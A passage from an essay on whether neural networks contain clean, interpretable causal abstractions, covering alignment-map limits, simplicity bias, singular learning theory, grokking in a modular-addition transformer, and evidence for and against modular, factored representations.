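The same experiments also contain evidence that training builds structure in the model. Sutter and colleagues tested the 410-million-parameter model at checkpoints throughout training, and it began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A reversible network with eight layers gave near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the first, so its IIA did not separate a model that does the task from one that doesn't. Smaller reversible networks, with one or two layers, reached perfect IIA only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

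The map therefore had to do less of the computation as the model learned. We would expect this if the model was learning to compute the variable itself and store it in an accessible form. In the equality network, simpler maps also gradually scored higher during training.

Sutter and colleagues say that the result inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they cannot justify this formally. They also point out that the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. That is a good reason not to assume that linear maps only measure what the model has learned. But it does not explain why linear maps do so much better after training, since the same kind of map could also have learned the task from an untrained model.

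A further experiment gives stronger evidence of the same kind. In the main experiments, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names absent from the training data, even non-linear maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still scored 100 percent and linear ones scored fairly high. The maps for the untrained model had apparently learned what to do with particular names, whereas the trained model had something that worked for names in general.

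### Control and prediction

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but don't regard it as a refutation. On their view, a causal explanation identifies what one could change to get a different result. The theorem is useful by that standard because it guarantees perfect control. For any suitable algorithm, some set of operations on the network has exactly the effects the algorithm predicts, and these operations can change one variable without changing the others. They suggest reading the proof as a recipe for constructing these operations.

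This is a weak form of control. To follow the recipe, an experimenter must already know which activations lead to which answers in every case the map covers. Someone who knows this could control the network without the algorithm, and would learn nothing from the algorithm about other cases.

Geiger, Harding and Icard largely agree, so they want tighter limits on the map when the aim is prediction. In practice, the aim is almost always prediction, because we see a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do in other situations or after further training. They argue that prediction requires the algorithm's variables to correspond to something native to how the system works. Otherwise there is little reason to expect a new input to set those variables correctly.

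Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an abstraction can help predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. For example, once researchers have located the variables a language model uses to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, they can present the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira, which should not affect the comparison. Variables located with linear maps helped to predict the model's behaviour on such variants, including ones where other prediction methods could fail. Roughly, the model answers correctly when it processes the new input with the algorithm it already has. An abstraction that helps predict behaviour on new inputs provides information about the network that a table of past responses could not.

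### Limits on the map

Another response is to restrict the alignment map. Interpretability researchers had a similar dispute about probing, which means training a small classifier, the probe, to predict a property of the input from a layer's activations. A probe might succeed because the network represents the property, or only because the probe has learned to compute it. Researchers expected interventions to settle this, because interventions test whether the network uses the information. Sutter and colleagues show that alignment maps have the same problem.

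Researchers proposed several remedies for probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, so they could discount that kind of success. Others plotted a probe's accuracy against its complexity, or measured how compactly the probe and the activations together could encode the labels. Sutter and colleagues say this debate was never resolved, and they see no principled way to choose the right trade-off for alignment maps either. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, while a map powerful enough to find them may also find variables that aren't there.

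Each layer of a network starts with weighted sums, so the network can easily use information that a linear map can extract. This is a reason to try linear maps first, but it doesn't prove that networks store everything linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks (which process a sequence one item at a time) that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way. They know of no causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model.

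Work from 2026 mostly tightens the limits on the map without resolving the dilemma. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) fixes the map in advance by keeping some of the network's own activations as the variables of the smaller model. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows linear maps but limits their size so that they cannot stretch the activations. Both restrictions rule out the theorem's construction, but they also miss any variable that takes a more complicated map to find.

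*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its measure can't rule out contrived maps. It recommends giving each high-level variable a separate group of low-level variables, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. It says these steps reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

### When two inputs always agree

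An abstraction can also mislead when its map is as simple as possible. Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two intermediate units, one copying x1 and the other copying x2. The output copies only the first unit, so x1 determines the output and x2 is irrelevant. Now suppose the two inputs are always equal, so the only cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Suppose someone proposes an abstraction with three variables in a chain, in which an input determines an intermediate value and that value determines the output. They match the input variable to x2, the intermediate variable to the network's first unit, and the output variable to the network's output. On the input (0, 0), the abstraction and the network both give 0. If an experimenter sets the first unit and its matching variable to 1, both give 1. Every intervention on the intermediate variable has the predicted effect, but the abstraction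 has the wrong input, so on (1, 0) it predicts 0 while the network gives 1.

Adding the condition "valid when x1 = x2" would make the abstraction's predictions correct, and a narrow explanation of typical behaviour can be useful. But the abstraction would still be wrong about the mechanism, even for the inputs it covers. Restricting the map would not reveal the error, since this map only reads off single values. The experimenter has to vary the two inputs separately to find it.

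No finite set of tests can guarantee that an abstraction will hold on untested inputs. For any abstraction that fits a network on the tested inputs, we can imagine a second network that behaves identically on those inputs but has an extra rule for all others. To trust the abstraction on untested inputs, we need some reason to think that training does not produce such extra rules.

### What a substantive claim needs

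The claim that a network has an abstraction is informative when it could have turned out false. The researcher should therefore choose the kind of map from network to abstraction before searching, and count the map's complexity as part of the explanation. The same search should fail on an untrained network, and preferably on rival algorithms that solve the same task. The abstraction should also predict behaviour on inputs that differ from those used to find the map, including inputs where features that normally occur together vary separately.

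The indirect object result for the trained 410-million-parameter Pythia model meets these standards fairly well. A linear map works on new names, and when the model is untrained, even maps more powerful than a linear one fail. This is decent evidence that training created a variable that distinguishes the two sentence patterns. But the result covers only one yes-or-no variable in one layer, on sentences with a fixed structure, and most of what a language model does is far less regular.

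## The argument that generalisation requires compressible structure

The main reason to expect a clean abstraction is that trained networks perform well on inputs outside their training data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give one version of this argument, which they call the Explanatory View. They define a system as structured if it is compressible, meaning that describing the process behind it takes fewer bits than listing the observations it produces. For example, an equation and the starting conditions reproduce every entry in a long table of an ideal pendulum's positions over time. Training data come from a world with many such patterns. On this view, a network generalises to the extent that it learns these patterns, and its internal mechanism then contains an explanation that researchers can extract.

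The argument has four premises:

1. The data contain regularities that one can state briefly.
2. A network that succeeds on unseen data has captured some of these regularities.
3. Training favours simple functions.
4. What the network captures appears in its internal computation as variables that an experimenter can intervene on.

The conclusion is that a short, faithful causal account of the network exists. Nothing in the premises implies that there is only one.

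### Regularities in the data

Learning from examples is impossible without some assumption about the world. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all learners do equally badly on unseen inputs when we average over every function they might have to learn. A preference for simple functions therefore helps only when the right answers follow a simple function. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) adds that this preference probably makes results worse on more random data. It also mentions an argument from physics that the laws of nature tend to produce mathematically simple functions, which are easy to learn.

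The success of science and machine learning makes the first premise hard to doubt, but "briefly" is relative. The rules of English are far shorter than all the English text on the internet, yet a full statement of them would still fill several volumes. A language model also has to store facts that follow from no rule, such as politicians' birthdays. The model is usually much smaller than its training data, so it could compress the data well without having a description much shorter than itself. The compressibility of the data therefore isn't enough to show that the model has a clean abstraction.

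### What success on unseen data shows

A simple counting argument supports the second premise. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on functions that take seven binary digits and return a single binary digit. Training used the outputs for 64 of the 128 possible inputs. There are 2⁶⁴ ways to fill in the remaining outputs, about 20 billion billion, and a learner that picks one at random gets half of those outputs right on average. A network that gets most of them right must have learned something that the training outputs and the remaining outputs have in common.

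But a network might have learned this structure in many small pieces. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that some networks memorise answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found something like this in four language models given prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, activation patching pointed to a few attention heads and most of the feed-forward layers (the layers of ordinary units between the attention heads). The attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt. This circuit kept 96 percent of the model's performance when the researchers froze everything else at its average. It needed only about 200 units, or 1.5 percent, in each of the later feed-forward layers.

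Many of those units respond to a recognisable pattern in the numbers. One is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the model's score for the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or within a certain range. None of them computes 158, but their small contributions add up to make 158 the top answer. Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program that matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to patterns of this kind. Disabling all the units for one pattern lowered accuracy on prompts that fit it by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent. Accuracy on other prompts fell by less. They also followed one model, Pythia-6.9B, through training. The same kind of mechanism accounted for most of its performance from the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, and they found no sign of an earlier, different mechanism.

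This would be a problem for the argument, because a few thousand narrow rules compress the addition table, which has about half a million entries for sums up to 1,000, but are still far from a short algorithm. But the criterion for matching units to patterns was fairly loose. A unit counted as following a pattern if more than 60 percent of the prompts that most strongly activated it overlapped with the prompts the pattern picked out. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that they could only look for patterns people recognise.

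Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found more order, partly in the same models. In all three of their models, the activations for a number lie close to a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle of period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position, so the circle records the last digit. Nine coordinates describe the whole helix. Patching values from the fitted helix into GPT-J, an older open model, raised the score of the correct answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activations and 6.1 for a general-purpose summary of the same size. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

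They propose that attention heads move the helices for the two numbers to the end of the prompt, layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers use it to produce the answer. They could not isolate the computation that combines the helices, and they accept that the models may also use other methods. The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models.

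The two accounts may partly describe the same units. A unit that responds to even numbers follows a wave of period 2, and a unit that responds to results between 150 and 180 might follow part of a wave with a much longer period. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to GPT-J's most important units as sums of waves, and these models performed about 75 percent as well as the real inputs. A long list of seemingly unrelated heuristics can therefore have a much shorter, though perhaps incomplete, description in better variables.

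Later work has not settled how language models do two-digit addition, which is one of the most regular things they do. *Close enough?* (2026) describes evidence that models add digit by digit, with separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, and that their accuracy depends on how closely the representation of the answer follows a sine wave. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) still works with heuristic units, and cites a pathway between attention heads that handles plain sums but fails on word problems and code. I expect the way models do less regular tasks to look more like the bag of heuristics.

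### Why training might favour simple functions

Suppose someone sets all of a network's weights at random. The network then computes some function, and *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that this function is much more likely to be simple than complex, because far more settings of the weights produce simple functions. Mingard and colleagues measured this by drawing 100 million random settings for a ten-layer network with seven binary inputs. They estimated the complexity K of each function f from how far a standard compression method can shorten the list of its 128 outputs. The probability of a function falls roughly exponentially with its complexity:

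P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b are constants. However, the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In an ordinary network, the two effects nearly cancel, so that the network as a whole is about as likely to be at one level of complexity as at another, and the training data can decide between them.

To test whether this bias is what makes networks generalise, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the initial weights from a distribution eight times as wide. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, but this was no longer enough to offset the number of complex ones. Networks that started this way still fit the training examples perfectly, but they usually learned functions more complex than the correct one, and they made many more mistakes on unseen inputs when the correct function was simple. This is good evidence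 because the architecture stayed the same and only the strength of the bias changed.

*Neural Redshift* (2024) found a form of the simplicity bias in common architectures with random weights, so the bias doesn't come only from gradient descent. According to *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), the choice of activation function can strengthen or weaken the bias, and the bias also causes shortcut learning, where a network relies on an easy cue such as the grass behind a cow. A shortcut may well have a short description, even though it isn't the rule the developers intended.

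The more serious difficulty is that K measures the complexity of a function's outputs, not of the network that computes them. One network could add numbers modulo 113 using a short rule, while another could store all 12,769 sums separately. K is the same for both because they compute the same function, but only the first has a short mechanism. The results on simplicity bias therefore can't rule out a messy implementation of a simple function.

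### Degenerate solutions

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, does distinguish between implementations, because it compares settings of the weights instead of functions. It looks at how much room there is around a solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε worse than the solution's. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

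where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient, and m makes a smaller correction. A lower λ means more room.

For example, suppose a network with two weights computes w₁w₂x when the correct output is always zero. Its loss is proportional to (w₁w₂)², so if either weight is zero, the network is perfect and the other weight can take any value. Here λ is ½. If the loss were w₁² + w₂², both weights would have to be close to zero, and λ would be 1. That is half the number of weights, the usual value for models whose weights can't vary freely in this way. Solutions whose weights can are called degenerate, and they take less information to specify because many of their weights don't need precise values.

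The theory makes a prediction about a Bayesian learner, which gives each setting of the weights a probability and updates it as examples arrive. After n examples, the learner prefers the region with the lowest free energy, approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss. If two solutions have equal loss, the odds in favour of the one with the smaller λ grow as n raised to the difference between their coefficients. With a million examples and a difference of 10, that is a factor of 10⁶⁰. *Patterning* (2026) calls this internal model selection. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) applies it to pairs of programs with identical outputs, where K would see no difference at all.

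Some evidence links λ to compressibility in large models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proved that λ log n is the leading term in the extra length of a message that first describes a model and then uses it to encode n examples. The paper also estimated λ for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with a higher λ were harder to compress, and for quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

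This only partly closes the gap in the argument. The theory describes Bayesian learning with many examples, but real networks learn by gradient descent. Many algorithms fit the training data, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, still asks mathematicians which of them training selects. Also, λ measures how much precision the weights need, and a network could need little precision and still have no small set of variables that explains how it works.

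### What theorems about world models prove

Some theorems seem to support the fourth premise, which is about what is inside the network. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that can pursue many different goals in the same environment must also have learned a model of it.

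In their setup, the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. When it takes an action a in state s, there is a fixed probability P of moving to state s′. Goals can have several steps, such as finding an engineer and then reporting a fault, and n is the largest number of steps. The agent counts as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

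|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and the agent is at least half as successful as an optimal agent on goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate is off by no more than 0.1.

Roughly, in the proof, the agent bets on whether an action will work at most k times in a series of attempts or more than k times, and it reaches its goal if the bet is right. A competent agent bets on the likelier outcome, so the value of k at which it changes its bet reveals how often the action works. Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

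The theorem does not hold for agents that optimise only the immediate result of their next action, because such agents can be optimal without their choices revealing anything about the probabilities. The 2025 proof also assumes that the agent fully observes its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment.

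More importantly, the procedure uses only the agent's choices, not its internals. Richens and colleagues state that they have proved that the choices encode a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A table listing the best action for every goal and every history of events would meet the theorem's conditions, and one could extract accurate probabilities from it, but it would contain no variable for any of those probabilities that an experimenter could change. The theorem therefore gives strong support to the second premise but hardly any to the fourth.

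Researchers can try to fill this gap with interventions, changing an internal representation and checking whether the agent acts as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that using this as proof of a world model risks circular reasoning. Expecting sensible behaviour after such a change already comes close to assuming that the agent has a causal model. But the experiment can still fail, and if a proposed variable has the predicted effects, that is evidence about the mechanism that no theorem about behaviour could provide.

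### A network that adds modulo 113

A small transformer trained to add modulo 113 is probably the best single case for all four premises. Nanda, Chan and colleagues describe it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 past a full turn. The network had one layer of attention with four heads, followed by 512 ordinary units, and it trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

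The network turns each number into an angle. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, addition then becomes rotation: 100/113 of a turn followed by 50/113 of a turn ends 37/113 of a turn from the start. More exactly, for a frequency k, the angle for the number a is wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents it by cos(wa) and sin(wa). It combines two numbers a and b using the identities

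cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

It then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

This is largest when c is the right answer, because the cosine of zero is 1.

A single frequency would make the network unreliable, because some wrong answer would always score 0.998, close to the right answer's score of 1. This network used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added their scores. Each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers, so the right answer stands out in the total. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5, and the number just above it would score about −2.

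Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the weights and activations. The weights that turn the 512 units into scores for the answers consist almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. The predicted waves explain between 93 and 98 percent of the variance in the activations along these directions. Sines and cosines of a single frequency account for most of the activity of each of 433 units. Replacing the activations of all 433 with values calculated from these sines and cosines raised the loss by only 3 percent and didn't affect accuracy.

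They also removed parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores seriously harmed performance. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 percent, so the five frequencies alone gave slightly better predictions than the full network. When they instead removed the ten directions from the units' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

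These results show a very clean abstraction by the standards of interpretability research. The alignment map is linear, the ten directions have meanings that one can write down in advance, and interventions on them have the predicted effects. This is much more than a good fit between inputs and outputs.

### Why the network generalised late

The network didn't learn this algorithm straight away. It soon reached perfect accuracy on its training examples but did badly on all other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

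Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They measured the loss using only the five frequencies, and the loss on the training data with those frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised, and the five frequencies played no role. From then until pass 9,400, performance using only the five frequencies improved, while performance without them got worse. Neither the ordinary training loss nor the test loss showed this change. Test performance jumped only in the last phase, up to about pass 14,000, when the network lost what it had memorised.

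The cause seems to be weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. The rotation algorithm can do the task with smaller weights than memorisation, so weight decay gradually favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never generalised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes later work in which Varma and colleagues treat grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. They used this account to correctly predict new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising if it is trained further on too few examples.

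*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains grokking with the learning coefficient, λ. Two solutions fit the training data about equally well, and the one with the smaller λ takes over once there are enough examples, sometimes abruptly. This fits the argument that generalisation requires compressible structure, although Nanda and colleagues kept the number of examples fixed in their experiment and increased only the training time.

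Grokking supports the third premise but also shows that the premise depends on the training setup. Memorisation was a stable solution for thousands of steps, and training replaced it only because the experimenters penalised large weights. When Nanda and colleagues provided enough training data, the network generalised without the delay.

### How far the example extends

The modular addition network shows that gradient descent can produce a clean abstraction that nobody designed. It's less clear how often this happens. Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results with other primes, other amounts of data and more layers, and the helices in language models suggest that networks sometimes find related solutions when they learn from ordinary text. But other small transformers have learned a different algorithm for modular addition.

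The task was also close to ideal, because it has an exact mathematical structure, the network did nothing else, and a single circuit solved it. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more and bigger circuits. Most of what a language model learns, such as which jokes are funny or how a lawyer would phrase a letter, has no known formula to look for. I think the example should make us fairly confident about small networks trained on exact mathematical tasks, somewhat hopeful about arithmetic inside larger models, and not much more confident about everything else.

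### Compressible, modular and understandable

Even if all four premises are true, a short description could be useless to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file isn't obviously easier to understand than the original. It is usually harder, because compression removes the repetition that readers rely on. Quantisation similarly makes a language model smaller without making it easier to understand.

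The modular addition network happens to be compressible, modular and understandable at once. Five frequencies are enough to summarise it. Most of its units fall into groups that each handle one frequency, so researchers can study the groups separately. For example, the 44 units for k = 14 affect the scores almost entirely through the sine and cosine of that frequency. People could understand the algorithm because they already knew trigonometry.

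None of these properties guarantees the others. A short algorithm might have parts that all depend on each other, and a network might split one regularity across several disconnected pieces, which some researchers call a fractured representation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on a further conjecture, which they call Explanatory Optimism, to argue that people could understand the parts. The argument from generalisation gives a reason to expect compression but much less reason to expect separate parts, because a network can have a low loss and small weights even if an experimenter can't change one part without disturbing the rest.

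## Whether training produces separate, reusable parts

A clean abstraction needs modularity as well as brevity. A system is modular if it divides into parts whose units interact strongly with each other and weakly with the units of other parts. Researchers can study a network piece by piece only if it divides into such parts.

Modularity is easy to confuse with sparsity, disentanglement and reuse. A sparse network has few connections or few active units. If each of a thousand units connects to five others chosen at random, the network is sparse but not modular, because any division into large groups separates many connected units. A network with disentangled features represents properties separately, such as an object's colour along one direction and its size along another, but the next layer may still mix them in everything it computes. Reuse means that one part serves several tasks. A language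 model with one adding circuit for prices and an identical one for dates would be modular, but it would not reuse its adder. Explaining this model would take longer than explaining one with a shared adder, and a researcher who found one of the circuits could easily miss the other.

A common measure of modularity is Newman and Girvan's Q, which compares a proposed division into groups with chance:

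Q = Σ (l/m − (d/2m)²).

The sum runs over the groups, m is the total number of connections, l is the number inside the group, and d is the number of connection ends attached to its units. The squared term is the share of connections that would fall inside the group if the ends were joined at random. Suppose a network has 12 connections and two groups with 12 ends each. If each group contains five connections, Q is 2 × (5/12 − 1/4), or about 0.33. If each contains three, Q is zero.

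In most artificial networks, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so researchers have to find groups of units by the sizes of the weights instead of counting connections. Using this approach in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan and colleagues found that trained networks usually divide into groups more cleanly than untrained ones. But a group of strongly connected units need not have a separate function. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2021), Csordás and colleagues searched for the weights that a network needs for each part of a task. They found that common networks often don't reuse the same weights when an operation comes up twice.

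### Why evolved systems have parts

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon made the classic argument for expecting modularity in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if its parts behave almost independently in the short run and affect each other only in aggregate in the long run. In a building with thick walls between rooms, for example, temperatures even out quickly within each room but slowly between rooms. To predict a room's temperature tomorrow, one needs the average temperature of the room next door, but not the temperature in each of its corners.

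Simon argued that complex systems that evolve tend to be like this, and illustrated why with two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Each makes watches of 1,000 pieces and has a 1 percent chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a piece. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he is interrupted, so he finishes only about 44 in a million attempts. Hora builds stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on, and he completes nine units out of ten. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. Evolution also proceeds in small steps that can go wrong, so it should produce complex forms much sooner when there are stable intermediate forms.

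Simulated evolution shows that this isn't enough. Circuits evolved for one fixed task usually work but have no clear parts. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon found that clear parts evolve when the task keeps changing but its subproblems stay the same. One of their tasks was to answer yes if exactly one of x and y is true and exactly one of z and w is true. Every 20 generations, they switched between this task and another that replaced the "and" between the two conditions with "or". The circuits evolved one part for each condition and a third that combined the answers, so evolution only had to alter the third part after a switch. Clear parts did not evolve when the tasks changed without sharing subproblems.

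Clune, Mouret and Lipson showed in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013) that penalising connections can also produce modular networks, even when the goal never changes. They evolved networks to recognise patterns on the left and right sides of a tiny artificial retina. Networks selected only for performance did not become modular. When selection also penalised connections, the networks became modular, often with separate halves for left and right, and they adapted faster to new tasks.

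### Which of these conditions gradient descent meets

Simon's argument applies poorly to neural network training. Gradient descent changes all the weights at once and keeps its partial progress, so a half-trained network doesn't fall apart as Tempus's unfinished watches do when he is interrupted. The closest equivalent to an interruption is further training on something new, which can destroy what the network has already learned. Training a network once on shuffled data puts little pressure on it to withstand this.

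Ordinary training doesn't penalise the number of connections either. Weight decay penalises the squares of the weights, so it can favour more connections. If two units carry the same signal, for example, reading it from one of them with a weight of 1 gives a penalty of 1, while reading it from both with weights of ½ gives a penalty of ½. A penalty on the number of nonzero weights would be closer to what Clune, Mouret and Lipson used, and researchers who want readable networks sometimes impose one.

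Goals that vary in modular ways are the most promising match. A language model's objective stays fixed, but its training texts combine the same subproblems in different ways, such as grammar with arithmetic in one text and grammar with geography in another. However, a model sees all these combinations mixed together, and a sufficiently large one could learn many of them separately. The philosopher Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, expects this to be the normal outcome, arguing that training usually finds a patchwork first and that there is little pressure to unify it once the predictions are good enough. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, similarly argues on theoretical grounds that fitting observations puts little pressure on a network to arrange its internal variables so that one can edit a single mechanism. Neither argument establishes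 how often this happens in practice.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known experimental case against expecting training to produce separate, reusable parts. Its hypothesis is that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured, entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent interfere with each other. The opposite, a unified factored representation, has a single mechanism for each concept and keeps different concepts apart.

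To test this, they needed two networks with the same behaviour and different histories. They found suitable ones in Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that takes a pixel's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre, and returns its colour. The user picked one or more parents from 15 displayed pictures, and an evolutionary algorithm made the next generation by altering weights and occasionally adding units or connections. Users could publish their results for others to continue. Nobody had to aim for a particular picture, and one line of descent led to a recognisable skull.

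Gradient descent had failed in all three attempts to learn the skull with the skull network's original, irregular wiring, so Kumar and colleagues rewrote the network as an equivalent one with ordinary layers. They then gave a second network the same layout with random weights and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull at 256 by 256 pixels. The two final images look the same.

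These networks have only pixel positions as inputs, so drawing a unit's activation at every pixel shows its entire behaviour as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Some units show the overall outline, and others correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. The whole network contains only 24 distinct pictures. In the network trained by gradient descent, most units show irregular patches and fine stripes that look nothing like a skull. None of its 12 internal layers is symmetric, and the symmetry appears only in the output.

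The researchers also changed one weight at a time and watched how the image changed. In the evolved network, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth, changing another makes the skull wink, and most changes keep the face roughly symmetrical. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the image without any recognisable pattern. The researchers selected which of these results to print, but they tried to show each network at its best and published the complete set.

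The results were similar for a butterfly and an apple. In the evolved apple network, changing a single weight swings the stem from side to side, while in the trained network the stem changes along with the apple's size. The evolved networks use unusual functions such as sines and bell curves, but trained networks with only ReLU units were disorganised too.

### Whether the researchers chose the wrong variables

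Pictures of single units can make an orderly network look messy if its variables lie along directions that combine several units. Suppose x is the distance to the right of an image's centre line, and a layer's two units have activations u = x² + x and v = x² − x. Neither activation is symmetrical about the line, but the output u + v = 2x² is. Rotating the layer's coordinates gives one coordinate that depends only on x² and another that depends only on x.

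Kumar and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They first redrew each layer using its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The result was slightly more orderly than the original units but still much less orderly than the evolved network. They then shifted a whole column of weights in a random direction, instead of a single weight. The evolved network's skull again changed in meaningful ways, while the trained network's skull became distorted.

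The second check is weaker than it seems. In the example with u and v, raising the weight on u from 1 to 1.1 changes the output to 2.1x² + 0.1x, which is no longer symmetrical. Almost any random change to the two weights breaks the symmetry, even though the layer contains a perfectly symmetrical variable. The first check is more informative, because principal components would find that variable here, where x and x² are uncorrelated across the image. Distributed alignment search would be a better test still. But any such order in the trained skull would have to be much better hidden than in this example, and the simplest reading is that the skull has none.

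It is unclear how far the result extends. The training data contained every pixel the network would have to draw, and the loss measured only the error in their colours, so nothing rewarded the network for representing the symmetry between the two halves. Doing so would have helped if, for example, half the pixels on one side had been missing. The other network had an advantage because people chose pictures they liked at every generation, and people tend to like symmetry. Kumar and colleagues describe how symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before the skull did, so later generations inherited it.

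Gradient descent may not be the cause of the tangling. Woolley and Stanley (2011) used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm as Picbreeder, but evolved networks to match fixed Picbreeder images instead of letting people choose. The resulting networks had considerably more units and connections than the originals. This fits Kashtan and Alon's finding that a fixed goal produces tangled circuits. Kumar and colleagues are careful to blame what they call conventional training instead of gradient descent as such.

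Kumar and colleagues have weaker evidence from language models. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but gave ten as the total of three chickens, two ducks and four geese every time. They infer that it used different mechanisms for different objects. But a single adding mechanism would make the same mistake if it received a wrong number for one of the birds, so the inference needs evidence from inside the model. GPT-4's correct answers to both sums are equally ambiguous, because it may have unified its methods for adding or just had enough practice with each. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on very many skulls might eventually learn that skulls are symmetrical.

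### Transformers that keep independent things apart

An experiment with very different data gave the opposite result. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on sequences generated by five processes running side by side. At each step, three of the processes each emitted one of three symbols, and the other two each emitted one of four. The researchers replaced each combination of five symbols with a single arbitrary number from 0 to 431. The transformers received only these numbers and had to predict the next one. The numbering did not indicate, for instance, that 17 and 203 shared a symbol from the second process.

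Each process has a hidden state that affects what it emits next. An ideal observer can't see the state but can work out how likely each possibility is from the sequence so far. For a process with three states, this takes two numbers, because the three probabilities must add up to one. Someone who tracked all five processes jointly would need a probability for each of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations of states, which is 242 free numbers. Someone who tracked each process separately would need only 5 × 2 = 10. (Two of the processes are slightly more general than this, but their states also take two free numbers each.)

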